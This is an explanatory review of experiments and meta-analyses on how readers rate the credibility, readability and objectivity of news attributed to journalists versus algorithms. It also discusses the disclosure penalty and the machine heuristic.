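# How readers judge the trustworthiness of machine-written text, and why disclosure matters

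## Machine-written news and how readers' judgements are measured

Machine-written news is news text worded by software, either a program that fills a template with data or a language model, which is trained on large amounts of text and composes prose on request. News organisations have published such text for decades, at first in weather and finance, and since 2014 communication researchers have run experiments on how far readers trust it. In a typical experiment, participants read a short article with a byline naming either a journalist or a computer, then rate the article for qualities such as accuracy and fairness. Researchers often use a false byline to measure how much of readers' trust comes from the text and how much from the named author.

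Disclosure here means any notice to readers that a publisher used AI, whether a byline, a one-line label or a detailed note. If readers trust a good text less only because it is labelled as machine-written, publishers who disclose lose trust that they would have kept by not disclosing. If readers ignore the label, it cannot warn them about a bad text.

### From templates to language models

Automated news began with weather forecasts. Graefe and Bohlken (2020), in *Automated Journalism*, trace the idea to 1970, when a researcher named Glahn described how a computer could put a forecast into words. A person writes a phrase in advance for each likely combination of wind, rain and temperature, and the program picks the phrase that fits the forecasting model's output. About eighty phrases were enough, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Guide to Automated Journalism* (2016). Financial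 news followed, since company results arrive as figures and investors pay for speed.

Automated sports reports also use templates. The journalism scholar Neil Thurman gave the New Statesman (2017) the example of a football sentence with blanks for the ground, the size of the crowd, the two teams and the score. StatSheet, a small American company that wrote up college games, used template sentences and about 5,000 phrases, according to Marketplace's *Robot sports reporter* (2010).

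Larger systems take more steps before filling in the blanks. In baseball, the software collects box scores and batting averages, runs statistical tests to pick out unusual performances or the turning point of the game, ranks these by importance, and arranges them in the story by fixed rules. People have to write the rules, including that the team with the most runs wins even if the other side had more hits. In Columbia Journalism Review's *Deconstructing stories* (2024), an executive at the Associated Press, the American news agency, describes working backwards from the finished story to every branch it might take, such as earnings rising, falling or staying flat. Before the British general election of 2019, BBC staff had to decide at what margin a "very narrow" win becomes an "enormous" one.

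The Associated Press began to automate its reports on company earnings in July 2014, using software from Automated Insights. Its output rose from about 300 such stories a quarter to more than 3,000. The Columbia Journalism Review guide cites an AP manager as saying that the share with errors fell from about seven percent to about one. The remaining errors tended to come from bad data or unforeseen cases. In July 2015, an automated story reported that Netflix's share price had fallen 71 percent since January. The price had actually more than doubled, but the software didn't account for a seven-for-one stock split.

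A language model can write a news story without the table of figures and the rules that a template system uses. Wasdahl (2024), in *Machine Credibility*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the headline of a Reuters story about a court ruling on the Internet Archive's lending of digital books and asked for an article in the style of Reuters, and the model wrote one. An editor can trace each number in a template-based article back to a cell in the data, but Wasdahl's request contained no data beyond the headline, so the model had to supply the facts as well as the words.

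Newspapers now use these models well beyond the data-driven stories that template software handled. For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran 186,507 articles from the summer of 2025 through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, which flagged 9.1 percent as partly or wholly AI-written. Weather articles had the highest average likelihood of AI use, at 27.7 percent, but the figure was 16.1 percent for science and technology and 11.7 percent for health, where few stories start from a data feed. The overall share is still far below what Kristian Hammond, co-founder of the template-software firm Narrative Science, predicted nearly ten years earlier in the Columbia Journalism Review guide. He expected software to produce more than 90 percent of news within ten years.

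Some publishers have since gone further. *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents* (Kahn, 2026) describes outlets in the United States, Canada, Croatia and Italy that use AI systems to research, write and fact-check their news. Columbia Journalism Review's *Automating local news* describes a company that lets a one-person newsroom automate its writing, publishing and marketing. The experiments that set the pattern for research on readers date from 2014, when machine-written news came from template software.

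### What the questionnaires ask

People mean different things by a good or trustworthy article, so researchers rarely ask a single question. They ask participants to rate how well each adjective in a list describes an article, usually on a five- or seven-point scale, then average the adjectives whose scores rise and fall together. Researchers find these groups with a statistical procedure called factor analysis, and in this field they usually follow a 1999 study by the media researcher S. Shyam Sundar. Sundar asked readers to describe news articles in their own words, reduced the answers to 21 items, and had other readers rate articles on them. The items formed four groups: credibility, readability (or liking), quality, and representativeness. Representativeness applies to a whole page or section, so studies of single articles leave it out.

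Graefe, Haim and colleagues (2016) developed scales for rating machine-written text in *Readers' perception of computer-generated news*. Forty people rated one computer-written article on 21 items, and the researchers kept three groups of four adjectives each. These scales differ from those in the two earlier experiments, by Christer Clerwall of Karlstad University and by van der Kaa and Krahmer (2014) in *Journalist versus news consumer*.

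| Experiment | Credibility | Readability | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerwall | informative, trustworthy, objective, descriptive | pleasant to read, clear, well written, coherent, not boring | no scale |
| van der Kaa and Krahmer | reliable, honest, accurate, fact-based | no scale | expertise, intelligence, authority |
| Graefe and colleagues | accurate, trustworthy, fair, reliable | entertaining, interesting, vivid, well written | coherent, concise, comprehensive, descriptive |

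Credibility, on any of these lists, is roughly how accurate and believable readers find a text, but the lists group some words differently. Clerwall counted "descriptive" towards credibility and "coherent" towards readability, while Graefe and colleagues counted both towards expertise. Two experiments can therefore report different results for "credibility" partly because they averaged ratings of different words.

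Readability is a more ambiguous term. In linguistics it means ease of reading, and *Chinese Automated Journalism* (Jia, 2020) defines it that way. The four adjectives Graefe and colleagues use for it come closer to measuring enjoyment. A plain report on a share price can be easy to follow and still score badly on "entertaining" and "vivid", so a low readability score in their data does not mean that readers found the text hard to read.

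These early experiments had no separate scale for perceived objectivity, meaning how fair and free of bias readers find a text. "Objective" is one of Clerwall's four credibility items and one of Jia's nine adjectives, and "fair" is part of the credibility scale of Graefe and colleagues. Averaging such items with others can hide opposing judgements. Many researchers suspect that people assume machines have no opinions, a rule of thumb known as the machine heuristic. A reader who thought a program unbiased but careless would rate it high on fairness and low on accuracy, and the average would look like indifference.

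Researchers also have to decide what readers are rating. Message credibility is how accurate readers think the statements in the text are. Source credibility concerns the named writer, and usually means trustworthiness and expertise. Outlet trust is trust in the organisation that publishes the article. (Older work calls this medium credibility and often means newspapers or television in general.) A reader can judge the three differently. An investor may trust the Associated Press, have no faith in software as a reporter, and believe every figure in an automated earnings story. Clerwall's readers saw no author's name, so their scores concern the message alone. Van der Kaa and Krahmer asked about both the news writer and the contents of the story.

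Adjectives drawn from reactions to human journalism may also not suit machine text. Wasdahl instead asked participants to describe a GPT-4 article in their own words. In a second survey, 261 people rated three GPT-4 articles on the resulting 26 descriptors. One version of the factor analysis gave five groups, which Wasdahl named quality, engagement, alienation, effort and coherence; another gave nine, including credibility and neutrality. The older questionnaires have no equivalent of alienation. But Wasdahl told every participant that AI had written the articles, and nobody rated a human-written article, so the descriptors may reflect being told this as much as the prose. Stalph (2023) raised a related objection about news built on numbers in *Exploring audience perceptions of and preferences for data driven quantitative journalism*. Interviewed readers' reactions depended partly on whether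 they could relate to the story and how much they liked statistics, which the standard adjectives do not measure.

### Separating the text from the byline

Every article has an actual author, the person or program that wrote it. Most also have a declared author, the person or program named in the byline. Experimenters can vary either one, and the two 2014 experiments each varied one of them.

Clerwall varied the actual author. He gave 46 Swedish media students an English text about American football, written by either a program or a journalist, with no byline. The program's text scored slightly better on credibility and the journalist's on readability, but according to Popular Science's *You Probably Don't Care If You Get Your News From A Robot*, only the difference on "pleasant to read" was too large to be easily explained by chance. The students could not reliably tell the texts apart.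 Of the 27 who read the program's text, 17 thought software had written it, and 10 of the 18 who read the journalist's text thought the same of theirs. Ryan Chittum, writing in the Columbia Journalism Review, found a worse problem than the small sample: the program's text recapped one game, while the journalist's analysed the troubles of three quarterbacks, so any difference in the ratings could have come from the subject.

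Van der Kaa and Krahmer showed 232 Dutch speakers, 64 of them journalists, a computer-generated soccer or stock-market report. A line on every page credited the report to either a computer or a journalist. The ordinary readers rated the two alike. The journalists trusted the supposed journalist more than the computer, by 2.48 to 2.00 on a five-point scale, although some were pleasantly surprised by the computer. One commented, "This is actually not bad for a computer." Because everyone read machine-written text, the experiment could not show how readers judge a journalist's text when it is credited to a computer.

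Putting the two designs together gives four groups:

| | Byline names a journalist | Byline names software |
|---|---|---|
| A journalist wrote the text | true | false |
| Software wrote the text | false | true |

Groups in the same row read the same text under different bylines, so a difference in their ratings must come from the byline. Within a column, the byline is the same, so a difference comes from the text. The grid also lets researchers check for an interaction, that is, whether a machine byline lowers ratings of human-written text more than ratings of machine-written text.

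Readers of an honest publisher would see only the two cells in which the byline is accurate. Comparing these cells helps an editor choose between a reporter and a program, but it cannot show why readers prefer one, because both the text and the byline differ. Graefe and Bohlken call such comparisons descriptive evidence, as distinct from experimental evidence, in which only the text or the byline changes.

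### Soccer and share prices

In December 2014, Graefe and colleagues ran an experiment in Germany that tested every combination of actual and stated author, journalist or algorithm. They recruited through the SoSci Panel, a pool of about 90,000 volunteers for scientific surveys, and 986 people completed the questionnaire. The Fraunhofer Institute for Communication, Information Processing and Ergonomics supplied two machine-written articles, one about a match in the second division of German soccer and the other about a German carmaker's share price. The researchers paired each with a journalist's article on the same event from a popular website, removing only the pictures. Every participant read one soccer story and one finance story, one under a journalist's byline and the other under an algorithm's, and rated both on the twelve adjectives, from 1 (complete disagreement) to 5 (complete agreement).

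| Story | Actual author | Declared author | Credibility | Readability | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | journalist | journalist | 3.3 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Finance | journalist | algorithm | 3.1 | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| Finance | algorithm | journalist | 3.7 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Finance | algorithm | algorithm | 3.7 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| Soccer | journalist | journalist | 3.8 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Soccer | journalist | algorithm | 3.6 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
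| Soccer | algorithm | journalist | 3.9 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Soccer | algorithm | algorithm | 3.9 | 2.1 | 3.6 |

Averaged over the two topics and with true bylines, readers rated the machine text 3.8 for credibility, about a quarter of a point above the journalists' text. They found the journalists' text more readable by a wider margin, rating it 2.9 and the software's 2.2. Both readability scores were below the middle of the scale, so readers did not much enjoy either text.

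The byline had less effect. Averaged across topics, articles credited to a journalist were rated slightly higher on all three scales, whoever had written them. Most of these differences, taken singly, could have been due to chance, and the clearest was in the readability of the machine text. The pattern was less uniform within topics. The machine text's credibility rating was the same to one decimal place under either byline, and the journalist's finance article scored slightly higher on expertise when it was credited to an algorithm. Crediting a machine seems to have somewhat lowered the credibility of the human text, while crediting a journalist barely raised that of the machine text, but the statistical test found no reliable interaction between byline and actual author.

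Graefe and colleagues express the size of these effects as a correlation, r, between a reader's group and their rating. For the actual author, r was .20 on credibility and .27 on readability. For the declared author, it was .05 and .11. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in ratings that is associated with the author. For credibility, that share is about 4 percent for the actual author and about a quarter of one percent for the declared author, so almost all the disagreement among readers had other causes.

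Most later work reports a different measure, Cohen's d, which is the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation of the ratings:

$$d = \frac{M_1 - M_2}{SD}$$

The standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between one reader's rating and the group's average. Dividing by it makes results from a five-point scale comparable with those from a seven-point one. For example, the journalist's finance article scored 3.3 for credibility under a journalist's name and 3.1 under an algorithm's, and the published standard errors imply a standard deviation of about 0.9. So d is 0.2 divided by 0.9, or about 0.22. If the ratings follow a bell curve, some 59 percent of the readers who saw the journalist's name rated the article above the average of those who saw the algorithm's. With no effect, the figure would be 50 percent. By the convention that Graefe and Bohlken use,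 a d below 0.2 is very small, from 0.2 to 0.5 small, from 0.5 to 0.8 medium, and from 0.8 large, with further grades above that. For two groups of equal size, an r of .20 corresponds to a d of about 0.4, and an r of .05 to about 0.1.

The experiment also tested an explanation that van der Kaa and Krahmer had suggested after their own study, that people who expect little from a computer might be pleasantly surprised and score its writing generously. If so, a journalist's article should score higher when readers believe that a computer wrote it. In the German data, it scored 0.2 lower on credibility and on readability in both topics. Graefe and colleagues noted that publishers might conclude from this that machine-written text sells better under a human name, and urged them to commit to saying truthfully who wrote what.

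How well the results apply beyond 2014 depends on the comparison. The byline comparison used identical texts, so differences between articles can't explain its results. The text comparison used only one machine-written and one human-written article per topic, so its results may also reflect other differences between those articles. Such differences may explain why, in the table, the machine text led on credibility by 0.4 to 0.6 of a point in finance but by only 0.1 to 0.3 in soccer, though the same institute supplied both machine texts and the same people rated them. Perhaps readers disliked something about the human-written finance article, which came from the website of a stock-market magazine, but one article isn't enough to tell.

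The readers were volunteers, better educated than the German public and more experienced with the internet. The researchers declined to generalise the results to topics that call for interpretation or opinion. They expected the software's prose to improve and the results of follow-up studies to favour it more strongly, at least until the novelty wore off.

It also matters that each participant saw both bylines, because they could compare a journalist's article with an algorithm's. A reader of a single news story can't do this. A few years later, Jia ran two experiments with Chinese news, without naming the author of each story. In the first, participants read only human-written or only automated stories, and the two groups' ratings differed only on expertise. In the second, participants read both kinds and rated the human-written news higher for readability and expertise. The second experiment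 had more than twice as many participants (308 against 125), so some of the extra difference may come from its greater ability to detect small effects.

Finally, the grid assumes that an article has one author, either a person or a program. In 2016 the Associated Press was already publishing stories that were only partly machine-generated, marked with a note that began "Elements of this story were generated by". Stalph (2023), in *Audience reception of news articles made with various levels of automation*, replaced the two-way split with articles made with varying degrees of automation, including none. In the American newspapers that Russell and colleagues audited, articles that mixed human and AI passages made up more than two-fifths of those that Pangram flagged.

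## Credibility of news attributed to a machine

In the German experiment of 2014, which covered two topics, changing the byline from a journalist to an algorithm barely moved readers' credibility ratings (r = .05). Dozens more experiments have followed, and researchers have combined them in four syntheses. Three are meta-analyses, which convert each study's finding to a common unit, such as Cohen's d, and average the results, giving more weight to the more precise studies. Graefe and Bohlken (2020) averaged 12 studies with 4,473 participants. *The Impact of Machine Authorship on News Audience Perceptions* (Wang and Huang, 2024) averages 30 experiments, and Kim, Lee and Park (2026) averaged 41 effect sizes from 31 studies. The fourth synthesis, a systematic review titled *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"* (Licenji and Hoxha, 2026), sorts the results of 47 studies by direction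 without averaging them.

| Synthesis | Material | Result for credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Graefe and Bohlken | 12 studies | no difference overall (d = 0.0) |
| Wang and Huang | 30 experiments | small penalty for machine authorship |
| Kim and colleagues | 31 studies | small penalty, for the named writer and for the text |
| Licenji and Hoxha | 47 studies, 28 with a codable result | no consistent penalty |

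For a publisher, the relevant measure is the disclosure penalty, the drop in credibility ratings when the same text carries a machine byline instead of a journalist's. Two of the four syntheses include many comparisons that do not measure this drop, which accounts for much of the apparent disagreement among the four.

### An average of zero

Graefe and Bohlken's zero is the average of two opposite results. In the experimental comparisons, where only the byline or only the text changed, readers rated human-written news as more credible, with d = 0.3. In the descriptive comparisons, where every byline was true, they rated the automated news as more credible, with d = -0.5. A meta-analysis typically weights each figure by one over the square of its standard error. The standard errors here are 0.03 and 0.04, which gives weights of about 1,111 and 625:

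$$\frac{1111 \times 0.3 + 625 \times (-0.5)}{1111 + 625} \approx 0.01$$

Among the German finance articles, the journalist's article lost credibility under an algorithm's byline, yet readers rated the machine's article more credible than the journalist's when both bylines were true. Readers can mark a text down for its byline and still rate it above a different text by a journalist. A comparison with true bylines therefore depends heavily on which two articles the researchers chose, and Graefe and Bohlken acknowledge that differences in article quality could explain the descriptive results.

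The experimental figure of 0.3 averages two kinds of comparison. When everyone read the same text and only the byline changed, credibility ratings were higher with the human byline (d = 0.5). When the texts differed and carried no byline, readers found human-written and machine-written text equally believable (d = 0.0). Graefe and Bohlken label these results "source credibility" and "message credibility". The labels are easy to misread because they describe what the researchers varied in these experiments, while elsewhere in the field they describe what readers rated. The 0.0 therefore does not mean that a machine byline has no effect on how believable readers find a text.

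The relevant estimate of the disclosure penalty is 0.5 standard deviations, which is large for a change of byline. In the German experiment, the largest of the twelve, the penalty was about 0.1 standard deviations.

### Effect sizes too large for the scale

The readability results give a stronger reason to doubt the sizes in the 2020 meta-analysis. Graefe and Bohlken report that readers found human-written news more readable by d = 2.8 overall. The figure is 1.8 where only the byline changed, 3.8 where only the text changed, and 5.1 where articles carried true bylines. The German experiment, which belongs to the same set, had an r of .27 for the actual author's effect on readability. For two groups of equal size, the conversion is

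$$d = \frac{2r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2}} = \frac{0.54}{0.963} \approx 0.56$$

The published averages are consistent with this. Across both topics and both bylines, readers rated the journalists' texts about 2.8 for readability and the machine texts about 2.3, a gap of just under half a point. With a d of 0.56, that gap implies a standard deviation of about 0.85, close to the 0.9 that the standard errors imply for credibility.

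With that spread, a d of 5.1 would mean a gap of 4.3 points, but the largest possible gap on a scale from 1 to 5 is 4 points. Readers in another study might have agreed with each other more closely, which would raise d for the same gap. But if the gap were 0.7 of a point, as it was between truthfully labelled articles rated by German readers, a d of 5.1 would need a standard deviation of 0.14, so nearly everyone in a group would have to give almost the same rating.

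The overall figure of 2.8 is also hard to reach. Five of the twelve studies measured readability, and the German experiment would supply about 35 percent of their participants even if the other four were the next largest in the set. If studies are weighted by number of participants, those four would have to average a d of about 4 to reach 2.8. A randomly chosen reader of the human text gives a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader of the machine text about 65 times in 100 at d = 0.56, and would do so 98 times in 100 at d = 2.8. The meta-analysis's byline-only figure of 1.8 is similarly hard to reconcile with the German experiment, where the r of .11 for the byline's effect on readability is a d of about 0.22.

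The margins of error also look too narrow. The overall credibility result has a standard error of 0.02, and an estimate near zero needs more than 6,000 independent ratings to be that precise. The twelve studies had 4,473 participants in total. Some, like the German participants, rated more than one article, but ratings by the same person aren't independent.

Graefe and Bohlken suggest that readers may have preferred the human-written articles in the text comparisons because those articles were better. That could explain a preference, but not one wider than the scale. In July 2026, the journal's page for their paper still carried the original abstract, including the "huge advantage" on readability, with no correction beside it. Graefe deposited the coding sheet in the Harvard Dataverse, a public archive, so other researchers could recalculate the figures. Until someone does, the 0.5 for bylines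 and credibility, which comes from the same procedure, is safer as evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

### Small penalties and missing ones

The two later meta-analyses found effects in the same direction. Wang and Huang found that machine authorship had a small negative effect on credibility. Kim and colleagues looked only at the source label and found a small, statistically significant reduction in both source and message credibility. The reduction in message credibility matters for publishers because it means that readers shown a machine byline believe the article itself a little less, as well as thinking less of the writer.

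An effect size of d = 0.2, the lowest value that counts as small, is a drop of 0.18 points on a five-point scale with a standard deviation of 0.9. If one randomly chosen reader sees a story under the journalist's name and another sees it attributed to a machine, the first gives the higher rating about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. An individual reader would not notice a difference of that size, but a publisher with millions of readers might.

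Licenji and Hoxha had more studies to draw on and found no consistent drop in credibility or trust when news was attributed to a machine. They recorded the direction of each study's result for credibility and trust when the study reported it clearly enough.

| Result for AI authorship | Credibility | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| lower ratings | 5 | 4 |
| no difference | 8 | 6 |
| mixed, or dependent on conditions | 9 | 5 |
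| higher ratings | 6 | 0 |
| total | 28 | 15 |

For credibility, 8 of the 28 results showed no difference, and mixed results were the largest group. For trust, 6 of the 15 showed no difference. These counts are less clear-cut than the abstract's summary that most results showed no difference.

A count like this can easily miss a small penalty. The median study in the review had about 336 participants. Split between two bylines, that sample gives a standard error of about 0.11 for d, so a study reports a significant difference only if its observed d reaches about 0.21. If the true penalty were 0.2 everywhere, only about 45 percent of such experiments would detect it, and the rest would report no difference. Averaging thirty of them would cut the standard error to about 0.02, a tenth of the penalty, which would make the difference clear. The count also gives a study of 100 people the same weight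 as a study of 1,000. Licenji and Hoxha warn against reading their counts as evidence of "no effect". They also note that one author did all the coding and that they could not obtain 29 of the 110 reports they sought.

Small samples can't explain the six studies that favoured AI, though. If every study had 336 participants and the true penalty were 0.2, a given study would have less than a one in ten thousand chance of finding a significant advantage for the machine. Six such results in 28 studies mean that the studies were not all measuring the same thing.

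One reason is that the review counts both studies that change the byline and studies that compare a machine's article with a journalist's as tests of AI authorship. It cites Jia's Chinese experiments, in which readers saw no author's name, as an example of no difference between news attributed to AI and to humans. A tally that includes text comparisons will count results in the machine's favor whenever the machine's article was better, as happened in Graefe and Bohlken's descriptive comparisons.

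Licenji and Hoxha cite the German experiment as an example of a negative effect, while Morosoli, van der Goot and colleagues (2025), in *The Transparency Dilemma*, cite it as showing that readers found machine-labelled news more credible. The experiment's ratings support both descriptions, depending on whether one compares two bylines on the same text or two articles with their true bylines.

The trust column is more one-sided, with four negative results and none positive. Licenji and Hoxha suggest that readers judge separately whether the information is right and whether a machine ought to be responsible for journalism at all. They offer this distinction as a way to organise the findings, and few studies have measured the two judgements directly.

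### Does the topic matter?

Many researchers expect a machine byline to reduce credibility more in politics than in sport or finance. Readers have little reason to dispute a final score, whoever reports it, but they may suspect bias or ignorance in a report on migration. Consistent with this, Morosoli and colleagues cite a survey in which 73.7 percent of respondents preferred human journalists for current affairs and politics, compared with 31.2 percent for sport.

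The syntheses only partly support the idea that machine authorship hurts credibility more when a topic involves values. Wang and Huang found that it lowered "news evaluations" more for socio-political than for environmental news. They analysed that outcome separately from credibility, although Morosoli and colleagues later cited the result as one about credibility. Kim and colleagues tested credibility and found a larger average penalty for topics that involve values, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

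Experiments that deliberately vary the topic mostly find that crediting a story to AI lowers its credibility on every topic or on none. Morosoli and colleagues showed 207 people a political or non-political story credited to a human journalist or to AI. The AI label lowered source credibility for both kinds of story. It reduced people's willingness to share the story only when it was political, and it didn't make readers feel more manipulated. But with about 52 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect a larger credibility penalty for politics only if the gap was at least about 0.8 standard deviations, so it could have missed a moderate one.

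Park and Molla also found that the label lowered credibility in every subject area they tested, while its effects on newsworthiness and readability varied by subject. Waddell (2025) compared a data-driven topic with a polarising one in a study of 820 people, *The Effects of AI Attribution, Source Priming, and Story Topic Polarization*, and found that the byline made no significant difference on nine of eleven outcomes.

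Zhao, Zhou and Wang found that partisan or conspiratorial content weakened the effect of the author label, and that people engaged with such content and were willing to share it even when the label said AI. The usual expectation is that readers of a political story look harder for reasons to distrust it, which would make an AI byline matter more. But a story that stirs readers up may leave them less attention for who wrote it. Both may happen, with different stories or different readers, in which case an average over political topics would show little effect of the label.

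The evidence suggests that readers find news less credible when it is attributed to a machine, and that the size of this drop varies little by topic. Topic more clearly affects what readers do next, such as sharing the article, and their overall opinion of it.

### The outlet and the kind of publication

Readers usually see a byline near the name of a news outlet. In *Machine Authorship In Situ*, Liu and Wei (2019) varied both the declared writer, human or machine, and the news organisation, which for some readers was the New York Times. Licenji and Hoxha report that the effect of the machine byline in that study depended on the organisation and the genre of the news. An outlet's reputation may lead readers to assume that someone checked the text.

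In *The Effects of Assumed AI vs. Human Authorship*, Lermann Henestrosa and Kimmerle (2024) gave people a text about wolves in Germany that a GPT model had written. They told one group that an algorithm called AutomatedTXT was the author and that the text had appeared on the science page of the Süddeutsche Zeitung, a leading national newspaper. Licenji and Hoxha report no difference in credibility between the AI and human attributions. The newspaper's name may have reassured readers, but only an experiment that also varied the newspaper could show this.

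In political news, an outlet can lower readers' trust as well as raise it. *Can AI Become Walter Cronkite?* (2025) reports an experiment in which people trusted human journalists more than AI ones, and found both story and outlet less credible the further the outlet's politics were from their own. Zoizner and colleagues (2025) compared the two sources of distrust and found that people judged AI-attributed news as negatively as news from outlets on the other side of politics. Partisan readers often judge opposing outlets harshly, so this penalty is larger than the small average in the meta-analyses would suggest. The difference may arise because an opinion of a news source is broader than a credibility score for one article.

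Ptaszek and Metzger (2026), in *Equally Credible?*, extended the comparison to social media. Participants judged news articles or social media posts labeled as written by either AI or a human. They rated AI and human authorship as equally credible, except that posts attributed to a human scored slightly higher than posts attributed to AI. Whichever label they saw, participants used similar numbers and kinds of credibility cues, which are features of a text or its source that readers take as signs of reliability. Their existing attitudes to AI did not affect the ratings.

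The exception for posts is plausible because a news article usually has an organisation behind it, while a post often depends on its author's credibility, so removing the human author takes away more of the basis for trust. Ptaszek and Metzger interpret the near-equality in light of rapidly changing AI and the public's growing experience with it. If familiarity is reducing the penalty, later experiments should find smaller penalties than earlier ones. But a year before, Morosoli and colleagues read the recent literature as moving towards more negative judgements of AI-labelled news. The experiments differ too much in topic, wording and measures to establish either trend.

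### Who really wrote the text

Wang and Huang found that a machine byline had a more negative effect when a machine had actually written the article. Kim and colleagues found a larger penalty when a person had written it, which seems to contradict that result.

The two results don't contradict each other because they concern different outcomes. Wang and Huang's result concerns news evaluations, on which machine authorship had no significant effect overall, while Kim and colleagues' concerns credibility. A machine byline could reduce the credibility of a journalist's article more than that of a machine's article, yet lower readers' general opinion of the machine's article more.

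In the German experiment, an algorithm's byline lowered the credibility of articles written by journalists and had little effect on that of machine-written ones. The interaction was not statistically significant, but it was in the same direction as Kim and colleagues' result. Of the three conditions Kim and colleagues tested across the 31 studies, only actual authorship reached statistical significance. Topic and "source orientation", meaning which source readers have in mind as they read, did not.

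It is unclear why a machine byline should hurt human writing more than machine writing. Perhaps readers expect plain, formulaic copy from a machine but become suspicious when a journalist's more opinionated prose appears under a machine's name. But studies were not randomly assigned to use human or machine texts, so other differences between them could also produce the pattern. A team that put a machine byline on a journalist's article may also have chosen a different topic, language or year from a team that used software-written text.

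In Kim and colleagues' data, a software byline reduced credibility less for machine-written articles than for journalists' articles. If this pattern holds, the average penalty overstates how much credibility publishers lose by truthfully labeling machine-written news, because readers see journalists' articles under software bylines mainly in experiments.

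## Perceived objectivity and the belief that machines have no opinions

Perceived objectivity is how fair a text seems to its readers. It differs from perceived accuracy, because a text can be wrong without favouring either side. The automated story about Netflix's share price was badly wrong, but nobody would have called it partisan. A reporter can also quote only one side of a dispute and get every quotation right. Perceived objectivity also differs from actual fairness, which depends on what an article includes, omits and emphasises. When supporters and opponents of a politician each think that the same article favours the other side, at least one group must be wrong.

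If readers assume that machines have no opinions, a publisher could gain their trust on divisive subjects by disclosing that a machine wrote the story.

### Where the machine heuristic came from

The idea grew out of a small experiment. Sundar and Nass (2001), in *Conceptualizing sources in online news*, gave 48 people the same six stories and told each group that a different source had selected the stories: news editors, the computer, other users or the participants themselves. With about twelve people per group, the experiment could detect only very large differences. Participants rated the stories higher in quality when they thought the computer had chosen them than when they thought editors had, but, as Waddell points out, their credibility ratings did not differ. They liked the stories best when they thought other users had picked them.

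*The MAIN Model* (Sundar, 2008) proposes that features of digital media give users cues, and that these cues bring to mind rules of thumb that users apply to judge the quality and credibility of the content. When the computer seems to be the source, Sundar suggested, people assume that it is "objective in its selection and free from ideological bias". Sundar called this rule the machine heuristic and offered it as the probable reason for the computer's advantage in the 2001 study.

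Researchers who study automated journalism extended the idea from choosing stories to writing them. Their argument has four steps:

1. Readers believe that machines have no opinions.
2. A byline that names a machine brings this belief to mind.
3. The belief makes readers see less bias in the article.
4. Because they see less bias, readers find the article more credible.

Many experiments tested only whether readers saw less bias under a machine byline, and took a positive result as a sign that readers believed machines have no opinions. Waddell objects that these experiments measured a supposed effect of the belief, not the belief itself. Readers might see less bias for another reason, such as a program's name giving no hint of the writer's background.

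### Do readers hold the belief?

Waddell measured this belief directly in the 2025 study by asking participants how far they agreed that a news story written by an algorithm must be objective, and that it must be free of bias. The average answer was 2.89 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), so the typical reader rejected both statements. Some readers did agree, as the standard deviation of 1.68 shows.

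The byline made little difference to these answers. Readers who saw an algorithm's byline agreed 0.20 points more than readers who saw a journalist's, but a gap at least that large would occur about nine times in a hundred if bylines had no effect. The data are consistent with anything from no effect to a rise of about 0.4 points.

The machine heuristic can be defended in two ways. First, people are usually unaware of using rules of thumb, as Waddell acknowledges, so a reader might reject the blunt claim that an algorithm "must" be objective and still read its article with less suspicion. Second, both statements mention an algorithm, so answering them could have brought the belief to mind even for people who had just read a journalist's byline, which would hide part of the byline's effect. Researchers could avoid the second problem by measuring the belief some days before the experiment,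 but they would then learn only who holds it, not whether a byline brings it to mind.

### Does a machine byline make news look less biased?

Several experiments on divisive subjects found that readers judge news to be more objective when the byline names a machine. In one, Liu and Wei gave 355 people stories about Obamacare, LGBT rights or refugee admission, under the name of either the New York Times or Fox News. Readers also felt less emotionally involved in the news when the byline named a machine.

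Participants trusted the New York Times more than Fox News. A machine byline made the Times seem more objective, but at Fox News it further lowered readers' opinion of the writer's trustworthiness and expertise. This is discouraging for publishers who hope to win over sceptical readers with automation, although the experiment covered only two outlets and a sample that favoured one of them.

An earlier experiment by Waddell (2019) put political stories under the names of right-leaning Fox News and left-leaning MSNBC. Readers saw less bias in stories by an automated author, which indirectly raised the stories' credibility. According to NewsLab, a journalism website, the most credible byline in that research named both a machine and a journalist. In a similar experiment on fiscal politics, only strong conservatives saw less bias under the joint byline.

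Two other studies are often cited as evidence that readers see machines as objective. Jia and Johnson (2021), in *Source Credibility Matters*, cite Wu's (2020) finding that readers thought automated political stories less biased than human-written ones. But they list it among studies that compared actual machine-written and human-written texts, so readers may have been responding to plainer prose. Cloudy, Banks and Bowman (2023) tested the effect of the declared author, using news about abortion. Their participants thought an automated source less biased and therefore saw less hostility towards their own side in the news. The participants were shown only a neutral headline in a social media post, with no arguments to dispute.

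Waddell's 2025 experiment, by contrast, found almost no difference in perceived bias, which readers rated 3.11 out of 7 under the algorithm's byline and 3.22 under the journalist's. They rated the article slightly fairer under the journalist's byline, but that gap was also small enough to be chance. Some articles made polarising claims, such as crediting President Biden's policies for a rising stock market, and the byline made no more difference to their ratings than to those of plain reports of the numbers.

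The studies may disagree partly because they asked readers to judge different things. Cloudy and colleagues measured how biased readers thought the source was, while Waddell in 2025 measured how biased they thought the article was. A reader may think that a program has no political motive and still notice that a paragraph praises the president. This distinction can't explain every difference, because Liu and Wei's readers found the news itself more objective, but researchers should still ask about writer and text separately, as they do with credibility.

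### Partisans and the hostile media effect

People with strong political views tend to see balanced news as slanted against their own side, which psychologists call the hostile media effect. The effect also has a relative form, in which everyone may see which way a slanted article leans, but the people it criticises think it leans further than others do. If readers believed that machines had no opinions, a machine byline should weaken both forms.

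Readers might also react with less hostility to an algorithm because it is a less credible author, even if they don't think it neutral. In a 2006 experiment, Gunther and Liebhart found a stronger hostile media effect among partisans when a text was attributed to a journalist than when the same text was attributed to a college student. They reasoned that people react more strongly to a credible source with a large audience.

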